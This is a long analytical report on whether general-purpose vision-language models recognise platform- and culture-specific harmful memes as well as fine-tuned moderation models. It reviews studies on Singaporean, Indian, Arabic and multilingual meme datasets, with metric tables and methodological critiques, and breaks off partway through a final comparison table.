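# Whether general-purpose vision-language models can recognise harmful content specific to a platform or culture

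## What is being compared, and what counts as sensitive enough

Content moderation means deciding which posts a social media service removes, labels or leaves alone. Human reviewers and automated classifiers have long done this work, and researchers and platforms are now also trying vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. Developers train general-purpose vision-language models ("general models" from here on), such as Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen-VL, for a wide range of tasks, not specifically for moderation. They train specialised moderation models on labelled examples of harmful and acceptable content from one dataset, region or platform. The choice between the two matters most when a post's harm depends on a local reference, a local norm or a rule that only one service has.

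In this report, a sensitive model catches what a community or platform considers harmful and leaves alone what that community or platform accepts. Statisticians use "sensitivity" only for the share of harmful content a model catches, which this report calls recall.

### From picture to label

Most current general models have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns them into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what the patches contain. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens, the words and word fragments it works with. In the models that *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes, this connector compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single "visual token". The third part, the language model, receives the visual tokens in the same sequence as the written ones. *A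 failure of Imagination* (2026), summarising the previous Qwen generation, notes that the image vectors enter the context like any other token.

For moderation, the sequence also contains an instruction. In *Detecting Offensive Memes with Social Biases in Singapore Context*, Cao, Shan and colleagues (2025) prompted their models to act as a professional moderator, analyse the meme in the context of Singapore society, describe it, list any groups it attacks, and finish with "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether it is harmful. In one version, the model received the caption both in the picture and as a transcript from character-recognition software, translated into English where necessary.

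The label comes from the language model's ordinary operation, which is to give every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small moderation model that keeps only the scores for "yes" and "no" and turns them into one number between 0 and 1:

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 1, s is about 0.73. That exceeds the cut-off of 0.5, so the model flags the item. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the cut-off without retraining the model.

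### Why memes are hard

A meme usually sets a short caption over a picture, and the two can be harmful together even if neither is harmful alone. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) illustrated this in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* with the caption "love the way you smell today" over a photograph of a skunk, which turns the compliment into an insult.

Their team at Facebook built Hateful Memes, a dataset of 10,000 memes, to test whether models could handle such combinations. They started from more than a million images in public groups in the United States, filtered these to about 46,000 candidates, and removed slurs, which are harmful even without a picture. Annotators rebuilt the memes on licensed stock photographs, and other annotators rated the rebuilt memes for hatefulness. For the hateful ones, the team looked for a "benign confounder", a minimal change to the picture or caption that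 makes the meme harmless. For example, the picture can show roses instead of the skunk, or the caption can be changed to a remark about how skunks smell. A classifier that uses only the caption must give the skunk and rose versions the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

Half of the test set is hateful, with 40% hateful only when the picture and text are combined and 10% hateful through the picture or the text alone. The other half consists of confounders (40%) and random harmless memes (10%). Guessing gives 50% accuracy. A text-only model reached 62.8%, and image-only models reached about 52%. The best model that combined picture and text reached 69.5%, compared with 84.7% for trained human annotators.

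That gap has since narrowed a good deal. Koushik, Treharne and colleagues (2026, *TRACE*) report 80.7% for a detector they trained on the dataset and 74.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from 2025, with no training on it. But published scores do not all refer to the same items. Facebook's competition on the dataset used a new test set, and according to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), an entry to the competition, the organisers added confounders built around the failures of one model.

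Hateful Memes tests whether a model can interpret image and text together, but it is a poor test of local knowledge. All the captions are in English, the source memes came from American groups, and the definition of hate speech resembles Facebook's own. The annotators also discarded any meme if they couldn't find a stock photograph that preserved its meaning, which probably removed many memes about particular politicians, streets or television programmes.

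### Platform-specific and culture-specific content

Platform-specific content breaks the rules of one service. For example, a knitting forum might ban all selling. A member who posts a photograph of a woollen hat with the caption "15 euros, message me" would break that rule, although almost any other service would accept the post and nothing in the picture hints at a violation. Real rulebooks contain many such rules. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the categories that the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou uses, which include prohibited commercial behaviour and intellectual property as well as legal and ethical violations.

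Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, treat an image's acceptability as dependent on the policy in force. Their test pairs 265 images with varying policies. Of these images, 262 appear under both a policy that allows them and one that blocks them, so a model cannot do well just by learning what dangerous pictures look like.

Some culture-specific content needs local knowledge to decode. For example, people in a river town might call their neighbours on the far bank "late ferries", meaning that they are lazy. A stranger who saw a meme of an empty office chair captioned "Our new late ferry starts today" would take it for a joke about transport. Other content needs no decoding, but communities judge it by different norms. A picture of a dozing grandfather captioned "battery at 2%" might pass as family humour in one place and as disrespect for the old in another. Knowledge and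 norms can also work together, as with a meme about New Year in Cologne in *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024). In that comparison of five countries, only the German annotators labelled the meme as hate speech.

Missing knowledge causes models to flag harmless content as well as overlook harmful content. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) discusses an Arabic meme whose caption translates literally as "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers take it as comic exaggeration in a couple's quarrel, but the English version led a model to flag it as hatred of women.

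An error is a knowledge gap if the model makes it because it does not know the reference, idiom, person or event. It is a policy gap if the model understands the content but applies a different standard from the platform or community. A written ban on selling could close the policy gap on the knitting forum, but the ferry meme involves a knowledge gap, so a written ban on insulting neighbours would not help unless someone also explained the nickname.

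### Ways of using a general model

In zero-shot use, the model receives instructions but no examples. The instructions can be long. For example, the zero-shot prompt in *AHA-Memes*, a 2026 benchmark of Arabic memes, tells the model to act as an expert annotator familiar with Modern Standard Arabic and four dialect groups, and gives definitions that distinguish identity-based hate from general offensiveness. One-shot use adds a worked example for each label. Wang and colleagues had native speakers choose examples typical of the culture in question.

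A third option is to put the platform's whole policy into the prompt. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, divide such a policy into definitions of the labels, the reasons behind them, and detailed criteria with exceptions. By their count, Bluesky's policy has 3,014 words and Meta's has 26,298, so the amount of guidance a model gets from a full policy can vary greatly between platforms.

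Unlike all of these, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on labelled examples. Cao and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. The result is a specialised moderation model built from a general one. Many studies in this field therefore compare the same model before and after fine-tuning. These comparisons measure what the local examples add, but provide little evidence about whether a different design would do better.

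### What "specialised" covers

Researchers apply the word to systems with quite different purposes.

Some of the systems compared are detectors trained on a single meme dataset. Koushik and colleagues start from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and retrain only the last few layers of its text component on about 8,500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. Wang and colleagues retrain two older detectors, PromptHate and Pro-Cap, separately on memes in each of six languages. Such a detector learns its dataset's labels, including any oddities, and has an advantage when the test items come from the same source.

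Other models learn from a platform's own moderation decisions. Lu and colleagues, most of whom work at Kuaishou, sampled 50,000 videos from the platform over six months, had experienced moderators assign violation categories, and trained the company's vision-language model on those labels. A model trained this way can learn the moderators' working habits along with the written rules.

Safety guard models are built to screen the prompts that people send to an AI system and the answers it returns. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, trained Meta's guard model on 13 hazards, from violent crime to false information about voting procedures. The list omits mere rudeness, which Bluesky labels. Chi and colleagues say the model is "not meant to be used as an image safety classifier", but researchers have run guard models from this family on social media posts. When a general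 model outperforms them on this task, the result is evidence against reusing guard models off the shelf, but it does not show that local training is useless.

Newer guard models make the boundary less clear. *Shieldstral* describes one that accepts any yes/no question about a text or image, and the model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) takes custom policies and covers 12 languages.

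### Counting errors

Suppose a test contains 100 memes, and local annotators label 20 harmful and 80 acceptable. A model flags 25 memes, of which 15 are harmful and 10 are acceptable. It passes the other 75, including 5 harmful ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all memes labelled correctly | (15 + 70) / 100 | 0.85 |
| Precision | Share of flagged memes that are harmful | 15 / 25 | 0.60 |
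| Recall | Share of harmful memes that the model flags | 15 / 20 | 0.75 |
| False negative rate | Share of harmful memes that the model misses | 5 / 20 | 0.25 |
| False positive rate | Share of acceptable memes that the model flags | 10 / 80 | 0.125 |
| F1, harmful | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) | 0.67 |
| F1, acceptable | The same, with "acceptable" as the target label | From precision 70/75 and recall 70/80 | 0.90 |
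| Macro-F1 | Plain average of the two F1 scores | (0.67 + 0.90) / 2 | 0.78 |
| AUROC | Share of harmful–acceptable pairs in which the harmful meme scores higher | 1,400 / 1,600 (assumed) | 0.88 |

When harmful items are scarce, a model can have high accuracy and still miss most of them. A model that flagged nothing here would have an accuracy of 0.80, but a recall of zero and a macro-F1 of only 0.44. Averaging scores across labels can also hide poor performance on one of them, which is a reason to look at each label separately. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 model given no examples reached an F1 of 0.68 on non-hateful memes and 0.45 on hateful ones. When it called a meme hateful, it was right 70% of the time, but it found only 34% of the hateful memes.

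AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on the scores behind the labels, not on any one cut-off. The 20 harmful and 80 acceptable memes form 1,600 pairs, and in the table, the harmful meme is assumed to score higher than the acceptable one in 1,400 of them. That number can't be determined from the flags alone, because AUROC could be anywhere between 0.66 and 0.97 with the same 25 memes flagged.

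Researchers disagree about whether to use AUROC. Kiela and colleagues recommended it as the main measure for Hateful Memes, and *GatedCLIP* (2026) defends it, arguing that services work at different cut-offs and may want reviewers to see the most likely hate first. Koushik and colleagues leave it out because a deployed system has one cut-off, and because AUROC treats both kinds of error alike, whereas they consider missed hate far worse than over-flagging. Their argument about the cut-off is sound for automatic removal but weaker for a review queue. Their objection to equal treatment applies just as well to F1, which they do report, because its formula gives a missed harmful meme and a wrongly flagged harmless one the same weight.

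### Three yardsticks for "sufficient"

No score is sufficient in itself. The studies in this field use, often without saying so, one of three standards.

One standard is whether the general-purpose model recognises harmful content as well as a specialised model does. This suits a service deciding whether to pay for local labels and training, but the standard is easy to meet if the specialised model is weak.

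**Matching local annotators** comes closest to what sensitivity means, provided that the labels come from the community. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, labelled the Singapore memes that Cao and colleagues collected, so a high score on them shows agreement with GPT-4V and only indirectly with Singaporeans. Perfect agreement is not a reasonable target either, since people applying the same definition also disagree.

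**Beating the system now in use.** A platform's managers may care about little else, but the bar can be low.

A model can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. On 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5, with the full policy in its prompt, clearly outperformed Bluesky's own system, with an F1 of 0.60 against 0.22. But judged against human labels supplied by members of the research team, Gemini missed a third of the harmful posts, and 45% of its flags were wrong. Bluesky's system caught only 12% of the harmful posts but made no wrong flags, so a service that especially wants to avoid wrongful removals might still prefer it.

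In Song and colleagues' results, which model did better depends on the metric. On policies that their specialised model had not met in training, Gemini 3 Flash had the higher F1, 74.2 to 67.0 on a 100-point scale, but both were well below the human judges' 91.1. The specialised model led by 70.4 to 55.9 on a stricter score, which gives credit only when a model handles the same image correctly under both the policy that allows it and the one that blocks it.

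## Regional memes: general models against models trained on local examples

Fine-tuned models usually score higher on regional memes than general models that haven't been fine-tuned, but this alone does not show that local examples made the difference. Fine-tuning also teaches a model which answer format to use, what counts as harmful under a particular definition, and how common each label is. A model can learn much of this from memes unrelated to the region. A study from Singapore helps separate these effects because it includes versions of a model trained with and without local memes.

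### The Singapore study

Cao and colleagues began their work as an entry to a competition on detecting harmful memes, held by AI Singapore, a national research programme. After removing duplicates, they had 112,277 memes. About 81,500 came from general collections, including Hateful Memes and several batches from Reddit. The other 30,816 came from Singaporean Instagram accounts, a Facebook page and the r/Singapore forum, including 18,917 from a single Instagram account, SGAG.

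Some of the local memes mean little to an outsider. One meme is about what happens when "the NEX YP meets the JCUBE YP". NEX and JCUBE are shopping malls in two districts of Singapore, and "YP" is slang that often refers to ethnic Chinese gangsters, so the joke stereotypes the people who live in those districts.

Most of the collections had no usable labels, so the team had GPT-4V write them, at a cost of about US$1,900. GPT-4V's instructions included the competition's definition of a harmful meme, which covers social bias based on race, religion, sexual orientation, nationality, class, age, gender, and illness or disability, but not violence or pornography. If a general collection already had human labels, the team usually gave them to GPT-4V and asked it to explain them. The scraped Singapore memes had no human labels, so GPT-4V labelled them all.

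The team kept all 2,897 memes from four Instagram accounts out of training and used them for testing. This is stricter than splitting the memes at random, which would have put the same account's templates and running jokes in both the training and test sets.

The main experiments used Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model with seven billion parameters. Cao and colleagues tested it untrained and then after standard low-rank adaptation on three sets of data:

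| Training data | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.697 | 0.638 |
| General memes | 0.792 | 0.758 |
| General and Singapore memes | 0.797 | 0.772 |
| General and Singapore memes, and Singapore Wikipedia | 0.804 | 0.787 |

The Wikipedia material consists of 715 questions and answers built from articles about recent events in Singapore and the pictures in them.

Training on general memes, Singapore memes and Wikipedia items together raised accuracy by 0.107 and AUROC by 0.149. General memes alone account for 89% of the accuracy gain and 80% of the AUROC gain. Adding nearly 28,000 Singapore memes raised accuracy by only another 0.005, or about 14 of the 2,897 test memes. Adding the 715 Wikipedia items then raised it by 0.007, or about 21 memes.

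In the paper's table, the Wikipedia material contributed slightly more to accuracy than the Singapore memes did, and the two contributed almost equally to AUROC. The paper's text, however, says that the Singapore memes significantly increased accuracy and that the Wikipedia material contributed less. The paper gives one result for each setting, all with the same random seed, so a difference of 14 memes could easily be chance.

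The team's other tests also showed little benefit from the local memes, with one exception. When character recognition and translation were run before the model, adding Singapore memes to the general ones lowered accuracy from 0.795 to 0.791 and did not change AUROC. In a variant of that set-up, the model tried again with some randomness if its first output contained no valid label. There the Singapore memes raised AUROC from 0.747 to 0.793, although accuracy rose by only 0.002. In the main test, switching to another form of low-rank adaptation, called rsLoRA, raised AUROC by 0.033 with no change in the data, more than twice the gain from adding Singapore memes in that test.

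### What the model learned from general memes

The general memes also had some connection to Singapore. GPT-4V had judged the unlabelled ones by the Singaporean definition, so training on them taught that definition too. They included nearly 3,000 memes in Tamil, an official language of Singapore, and a collection partly in Chinese. The team withheld the Tamil memes' original labels from GPT-4V because the memes came from Indian users, whose standards might differ from Singaporeans'.

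The untrained model's prompt mentioned Singapore society but did not list the eight kinds of bias. The model therefore had to work without the definition, while every trained version had been trained on tens of thousands of examples of how GPT-4V applied it. Some of the untrained model's deficit was therefore probably a policy gap. Putting the definition in the prompt would have been an easy way to find out how much.

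Part of the gain from training can come from learning to answer in the required format. Training raised the accuracy of the team's second model, LLaVA-NeXT, from 0.332 to 0.726, but the untrained version often produced repeated gibberish or ignored the output format. With character recognition and translation added, the untrained version scored 0.421, and letting it retry after an invalid answer raised that to 0.650. The trained version scored 0.806 in the same set-up, so more than half of the gap between 0.421 and 0.806 was due to unusable answers. Qwen2-VL followed the format much better, and retries made no difference to its untrained score.

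### GPT-4V as the judge

GPT-4V also labelled the test set. The team checked the labels on 0.1% of the images that had no human labels, which would amount to about 31 Singapore memes, including three from the four test accounts. The accuracy of 0.80 measures agreement with GPT-4V, whose labels the model was also trained on.

The small contribution of the local memes is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose GPT-4V did not know what "YP" means and labelled the meme about the two malls harmless. A model that had learned the term from other Singaporean memes might correctly flag the meme, and the test would count that as an error. Local knowledge can raise the score only where GPT-4V already had it. The local memes may add little, or the test may be unable to detect what they add. Singaporeans would have to relabel the test memes to settle which is true. Cao and colleagues say that Qwen2-VL may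 sometimes be right where the label is wrong, and they suggest a test set labelled by human experts as future work.

Some independent evidence suggests that the first reading is partly true. *MemeCULT-1K* (2026) collects 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, English and Hindi, and records what readers need to understand each one. It classifies 33.9% as requiring prior cultural knowledge and 17.1% as requiring recognition of a particular person or other entity. The dataset tests understanding, not harm, and Singaporean memes may well differ. Still, if outsiders can follow many of the memes in a regional collection, local training has less room to help, and an average over the whole collection will hide how models perform on those that require cultural knowledge.

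### MemeLens: 38 datasets in nine languages

*MemeLens* (Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison that uses labels from the datasets' original creators. It combines 38 public meme datasets in English, Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Spanish, Hindi, Romanian and Russian, counting each task and language separately. The memes come from 15 collections. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on all of the roughly 178,000 training items together, and also on each dataset separately. They also tested it and other general models without fine-tuning. Of these, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, did best.

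| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 55.1% | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 61.2% | 0.533 |
| Text-only classifier, trained | 65.0% | 0.460 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on each dataset separately | 71.0% | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on all datasets together | 74.1% | 0.625 |

GPT-4.1 trails the best trained model by 13 points in accuracy and 0.09 in macro-F1. The text-only classifier has higher accuracy than GPT-4.1 but lower macro-F1.

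The Arabic hate dataset shows how this can happen. The text-only classifier has an accuracy of 74.6% and a macro-F1 of 0.427, exactly the scores of a model that never flags anything when about three quarters of the memes are acceptable. Training had taught it which label is more common, information an untrained model lacks, so accuracy on unbalanced data exaggerates what training adds. The jointly trained Qwen3-VL was not much better on these memes, with 77.2% and 0.546. The version trained on the Arabic dataset alone did better than the jointly trained one, reaching 80% and 0.65.

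The averages also cover far more than moderation, since the 20 tasks include spotting metaphors, recognising fake images and naming the intention behind a meme. On the tasks that Shahroor and colleagues group as safety and moderation, training raised Qwen3-VL's macro-F1 from 0.52 to 0.61, the smallest gain of the five groups. On humour and sarcasm, training raised the score from 0.30 to 0.63. Datasets of intentions or degrees of humour have their own categories and boundaries, which a model can hardly guess without examples. The gain of 0.09 on safety and moderation is more relevant to a moderation team.

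### Comparing languages

Average scores by language depend heavily on which tasks exist in each language, so they do not isolate the effect of culture. The jointly trained model has its lowest average in English, at 0.560, and its highest in Spanish, at 0.796. English has 20 datasets, including several on humour, sarcasm and degrees of offensiveness, while Spanish has only one, with a yes/no label for hate.

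The memes of Multi3Hate, the five-country comparison by Bui and colleagues, allow a closer match, because the same meme templates appear in each language. Shahroor and colleagues set their trained model's accuracy beside the best zero-shot result that Bui and colleagues had published for the corresponding country:

| Language (country) | Best published zero-shot | Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B | Difference in points |
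|---|---|---|---|
| English (United States) | 75.8% | 74.1% | −1.7 |
| German (Germany) | 72.2% | 75.4% | +3.2 |
| Chinese (China) | 68.7% | 77.0% | +8.3 |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 69.2% | 80.0% | +10.8 |
| Hindi (India) | 63.1% | 75.4% | +12.3 |

The untrained models led only in English and trailed most in Hindi, as one would expect if general models know American norms best. But the trained model's test sets have just 61 memes per language, so one meme is worth 1.6 points and the sampling error on each score is about five points. The team also took the zero-shot figures from the earlier paper and did not rerun those models on the same 61 memes. Outside English, the trained model leads in every language, by almost nine points on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The results are still weak evidence about any single country, and they concern parallel versions of the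 same memes, not native content.

The team also fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on Hateful Memes alone and tested it on the full collection, where it scored 56.9% accuracy and 0.495 macro-F1, barely above Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning. In the Singapore study, by contrast, most of the gain came from training on memes from elsewhere. A likely reason is that GPT-4V applied one definition of harm to much of that study's training data and all of its test data, whereas the 38 datasets use many definitions and some have nothing to do with hate. Training on foreign memes seems to help when the definition of harm stays the same. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, but Wang and colleagues test it more directly by moving detectors between languages.

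### Chinese memes

Until recently, researchers had little data for testing detection in Chinese. *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates* (2026) describes ToxiCN MM as the first systematic dataset of harmful Chinese memes. *From Shallow Humor to Metaphor* (2025), which uses the dataset alongside two English ones, reports that it contains 12,000 memes from Weibo, Baidu Tieba and other platforms. The creators of ToxiCN MM released it with a baseline detector, and later researchers have tried to improve Chinese detection by supplying background knowledge. Memes from Chinese platforms can contain references that would not appear in a parallel version of an English meme.

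The Chinese tests of harmful content in MemeLens, a collection of 38 datasets, are the 61 Multi3Hate memes and 1,170 memes labelled by degree of offensiveness. The collection does not include ToxiCN MM. On the larger set, the jointly trained model reached 83% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.535, and the text-only classifier reached 80% and 0.485. So both did well on the most common label and poorly on at least some of the others.

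### Four Indian languages

Models trained on local examples have mostly performed better so far, but a specialised model can be weak competition. The clearest example is a 2025 competition on memes in Hindi, Gujarati, Bangla and Bodo, a language of north-east India, held as part of the yearly HASOC (Hate Speech and Offensive Content Identification) series. According to Ghosh, Das and colleagues in *Overview of the HASOC Track at FIRE 2025*, the organisers collected real memes from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and image searches. Fourteen students aged 20 to 25, all native speakers of the languages, labelled them. This avoids the main weakness of the Singapore test, although students of that age are a narrow sample of any language community.

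Each of the 20 teams had to label every meme for sentiment, sarcasm, vulgarity and abuse. The official score is the average of the four macro-F1 scores, so it does not measure abuse detection alone. The best scores were 0.628 in Bangla, 0.631 in Bodo, 0.657 in Hindi and 0.675 in Gujarati. A system that always gave the most common label would score about 0.39 in Bangla, if the test set has the same label proportions as the training set.

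The team that won in Bangla, Hindi and Gujarati also ran an untrained general model on the same test memes. Hassan, Migaev and colleagues, in *Bridging Modalities for Hate Speech Detection in Memes*, report these macro-F1 scores:

| Language | Training memes | Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | Trained text classifier | Team's final combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla | 2,693 | 0.595 | 0.599 | 0.628 |
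| Hindi | 1,141 | 0.592 | 0.650 | 0.657 |
| Gujarati | 889 | 0.595 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| Bodo | 378 | 0.463 | 0.574 | 0.622 |

In Bangla, the paper's figures show that Gemini without fine-tuning beat one fine-tuned model, which combined image and text encoders, and was level with the fine-tuned text classifiers. The authors' statement that it outperformed the fine-tuned models in Bangla is therefore too broad. Gemini trailed by about 0.06 in Hindi and Gujarati and by 0.11 in Bodo.

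The advantage of training is smallest in Bangla and largest in Bodo, even though Bangla has seven times as many training memes, which suggests that the number of local examples is not what matters most. Gemini scored almost the same in the three larger languages but much lower in Bodo, which suggests that it reads Bodo poorly. The labels may also have contributed. The Bodo training set has no memes with neutral sentiment, and 339 of its 378 memes are labelled sarcastic. A trained system learns both patterns, while an untrained one that answers "neutral" is likely to lose a point each time. Hassan and colleagues also suspect that the Bodo annotation is inconsistent, because their system improved when they trained it on Bodo separately.

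Their trained text classifier also depended on a general model, because it did not process the images itself. A Gemini model read each caption, translated it into English and described the image, and the classifier learned to assign labels from those texts. For each language and label, the team's final entry used whichever method had done best in validation, and the candidates included Gemini's own answers. The winning system was therefore a hybrid that relied on a general model to read much of the content and used local labels to help determine which memes belonged in each category.

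Giving Gemini examples was less effective than training on them. For each test meme, the team retrieved ten training memes with similar captions or images and put them in the prompt with their labels. The score rose by 0.04 in Bodo, hardly changed in Hindi and Gujarati, and fell by 0.05 in Bangla.

Some of the other entries scored low enough for a general model to match them. *A Transformer-based approach to Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification* (Prakash, Kedia and colleagues) reports scores between 0.57 and 0.61 for systems trained for each language. *A Multi-Modal Ensemble Approach for Hate Speech and Offensive Content Detection* (Bohra and Sharma) reports 0.56 to 0.61, and second place in Bangla. *Multimodal Hate Speech and Offensive Content Classification in Code-Mixed Indian Language Memes* (Nandam and Madasamy) reports 0.58 to 0.62, which put the team in the top five in every language.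 In Hindi, the third-placed team scored 0.596 and the fifth-placed team 0.585, so Gemini, which scored 0.592 without any training on the task, would have come fourth or fifth among 18 teams. In Bodo, Gemini would have finished below ninth place.

Many of these specialised systems inherit limits from the models they are built on. They combine a language model for Indian languages with the image component of CLIP, and Prakash and colleagues found that CLIP, trained mainly on English, failed to connect pictures with captions in the Indian languages. Using the images made their Bodo results worse, so their final Bodo system used only the text. They also report that vulgarity and abuse were easier to classify than sentiment and sarcasm, with macro-F1 for the first two generally above 0.70 on their validation data. A system with an overall score of 0.60 can therefore be better at detecting abuse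 than that score suggests.

### The same comparison in English

General models also lag behind trained detectors on some English memes, so missing local knowledge may not be the only reason they lag on regional ones. On Hateful Memes, which has English captions and American sources, Gemini 2.5 Flash trailed Koushik and colleagues' trained detector by almost seven points. Shahroor and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-VL reached 79.8%, about a point below that detector. Gemini's gap of six or seven points to these trained models is hard to attribute to a lack of knowledge about American culture.

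The average over the 38 datasets, 20 of which are in English, supports the same conclusion. If GPT-4.1 had matched the trained model on all the English datasets, it would have had to trail by about 27 points on the other 18 to produce the overall gap of 13. That is possible but implausible. The English part of Multi3Hate is a counterexample, but the untrained model led there by only 1.7 points, or about one meme.

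Labels partly explain low scores on English memes too. Memotion, a set of English memes labelled for humour, sarcasm and offensiveness, is an extreme case. *On VLMs for Diverse Tasks in Multimodal Meme Classification* (2025) reports that five crowd workers judged each meme and the majority decided. On the sarcasm labels, the jointly trained Qwen3-VL reached 50% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.167, the same as a model that always chooses the most common of the four labels. It had learned nothing useful from almost 5,000 training memes about how those annotators chose between the labels. Low scores like this one are little evidence of whether a model understands the culture.

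Only the part of a regional gap that exceeds the English gap can therefore be attributed to region. Suppose training adds seven points on English memes and twelve on Hindi ones, with the same model, amount of training data and labelling rules. About five points would then be attributable to language and culture. The Multi3Hate figures come closest to such a comparison and suggest that the excess is real in some languages, but there are too few of them to estimate its size reliably.

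### Which generation of models these results cover

The general models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't establish the limits of late-2026 frontier models. GPT-4V and LLaVA-NeXT are the oldest, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B are the newest. In the MemeLens comparison, GPT-4.1, with no local training, closed about a third of the macro-F1 gap between an eight-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning and the fine-tuned model. The general model was also sometimes chosen with little testing. Hassan and colleagues picked Gemini 2.5 Flash over GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus after trying each on 20 training memes.

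If an older model labelled the local examples, a newer general model could do better without being fine-tuned on them. Cao and colleagues warn that this might be true of their own labels, which are only as accurate as GPT-4V. Labels from local people are not limited by a model's accuracy, but they also become outdated as slang and public figures change.

*MemeBench* (2026), like the South Asian collection, tests whether a model understands memes rather than whether it can moderate them. It has 768 Chinese memes from the video site Bilibili and 485 English ones, centred on anime, comics and games. A model that can explain the meme about the two malls may still have a policy gap.

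## One model for many languages: memes from six communities

A service that operates in many languages rarely has thousands of labelled memes in each. It could train a detector in one language and use it in others, or use one general model everywhere. Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. The detectors did well in languages close to their training language and badly in distant ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no training on the task, performed more evenly. This is the main evidence that specialised models are not the better choice everywhere.

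### The memes and the prompts

The team used six public datasets and kept each one's own labels:

| Language | Dataset | Memes | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Prop2Hate | 3,061 | 13.0% |
| Bengali | BHM | 6,852 | 37.3% |
| English | Hateful Memes | 5,029 | 36.0% |
| German | GerMemeHate | 179 | 58.1% |
| Italian | DANKMEMES | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Spanish | DIMEMEX | 2,263 | 17.1% |

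The Spanish dataset has a third label, "inappropriate content", which covers another 20.9% of its memes.

Wang and colleagues present all six datasets as native content. That description fits the Bengali memes, which mix languages and joke about local politics, and the Spanish ones, which contain Mexican forms of machismo and class prejudice. It fits the English memes less well because Facebook's team rebuilt them using stock photographs.

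The German memes are probably translations. *GerMemeHate* (Gold, Aggarwal and Zesch, 2021) describes a dataset of the same name, made by translating 230 memes from Hateful Memes. Wang and colleagues use that name but cite Bui and colleagues, whose parallel memes are also translations. The origin of the German labels is unclear too. When two German speakers relabelled the 230 memes, they judged 38% hateful, or about 87, compared with 52% under the original labels. The German set in the six-language study contains 104 hateful memes, so if it comes from GerMemeHate, it cannot use the German speakers' labels.

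The seven general models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the older InstructBLIP, and two versions of CogVLM2, one trained mainly on Chinese and the other mainly on English. Each model received the picture, the caption and the list of labels, and had to give a label with a reason of no more than 15 words. The team wrote the instructions in English or in the language of the meme, with or without a worked example for each label.

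The prompt named the task but did not define hate, and the datasets differed in what they counted as hateful. A definition would probably have prevented some of the models' errors.

### Detectors outside their training language

PromptHate, one of the two specialised detectors, turns classification into a text prompt for a pretrained language model. The other, Pro-Cap, uses a vision-language model to describe the picture, then passes the description and caption to a text-only classifier. Wang and colleagues trained each detector separately on each of the six datasets and tested it on the others.

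How well a detector trained on one language worked on another depended heavily on the pair. PromptHate trained on Spanish memes did well on Italian ones, for example, but between distant languages the detectors scored far below Gemini. With English instructions and no examples, Gemini's macro-F1 stayed between 0.61 and 0.76 in all six languages. A service with no labelled memes in a language would therefore take a considerable risk by using a detector trained on an unrelated language.

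The detectors may have failed for reasons other than a lack of cultural knowledge. A classifier built on a language model that handles Bengali poorly would fail on Bengali memes even if it could identify every reference in them. The datasets also define hate differently, and the Spanish dataset has a different number of labels from the others.

An experiment by Gold and colleagues shows how much language alone can matter. Their English detector reached a macro-F1 of 0.66 on the English versions of their memes. They then tested two systems on the German versions, which had the same pictures and labels. One used a multilingual language model, was trained on English memes, and scored 0.54. The other was trained on machine-translated memes and scored 0.56. Cultural differences cannot explain the drop of at least 0.10, because the jokes and the standard of judgement had not changed. Gold and colleagues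 point to the lack of a German model as good as the one behind their English detector.

The transfer results also don't show which approach is better when a service does have local labels. An average over six languages favours a general model because each detector was trained on memes in only one of them, whereas a real service could train a separate detector for each language.

Wang and colleagues present the detectors' scores as a heatmap and discuss mainly how they transfer. For a rough comparison in the home language, their Gemini scores can be set beside those of the Qwen3-VL models that Shahroor and colleagues trained on two of the same datasets:

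| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on this dataset | Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on all 38 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prop2Hate (Arabic) | 0.756 | 0.650 | 0.546 |
| Hateful Memes (English) | 0.650 | 0.740 | 0.782 |

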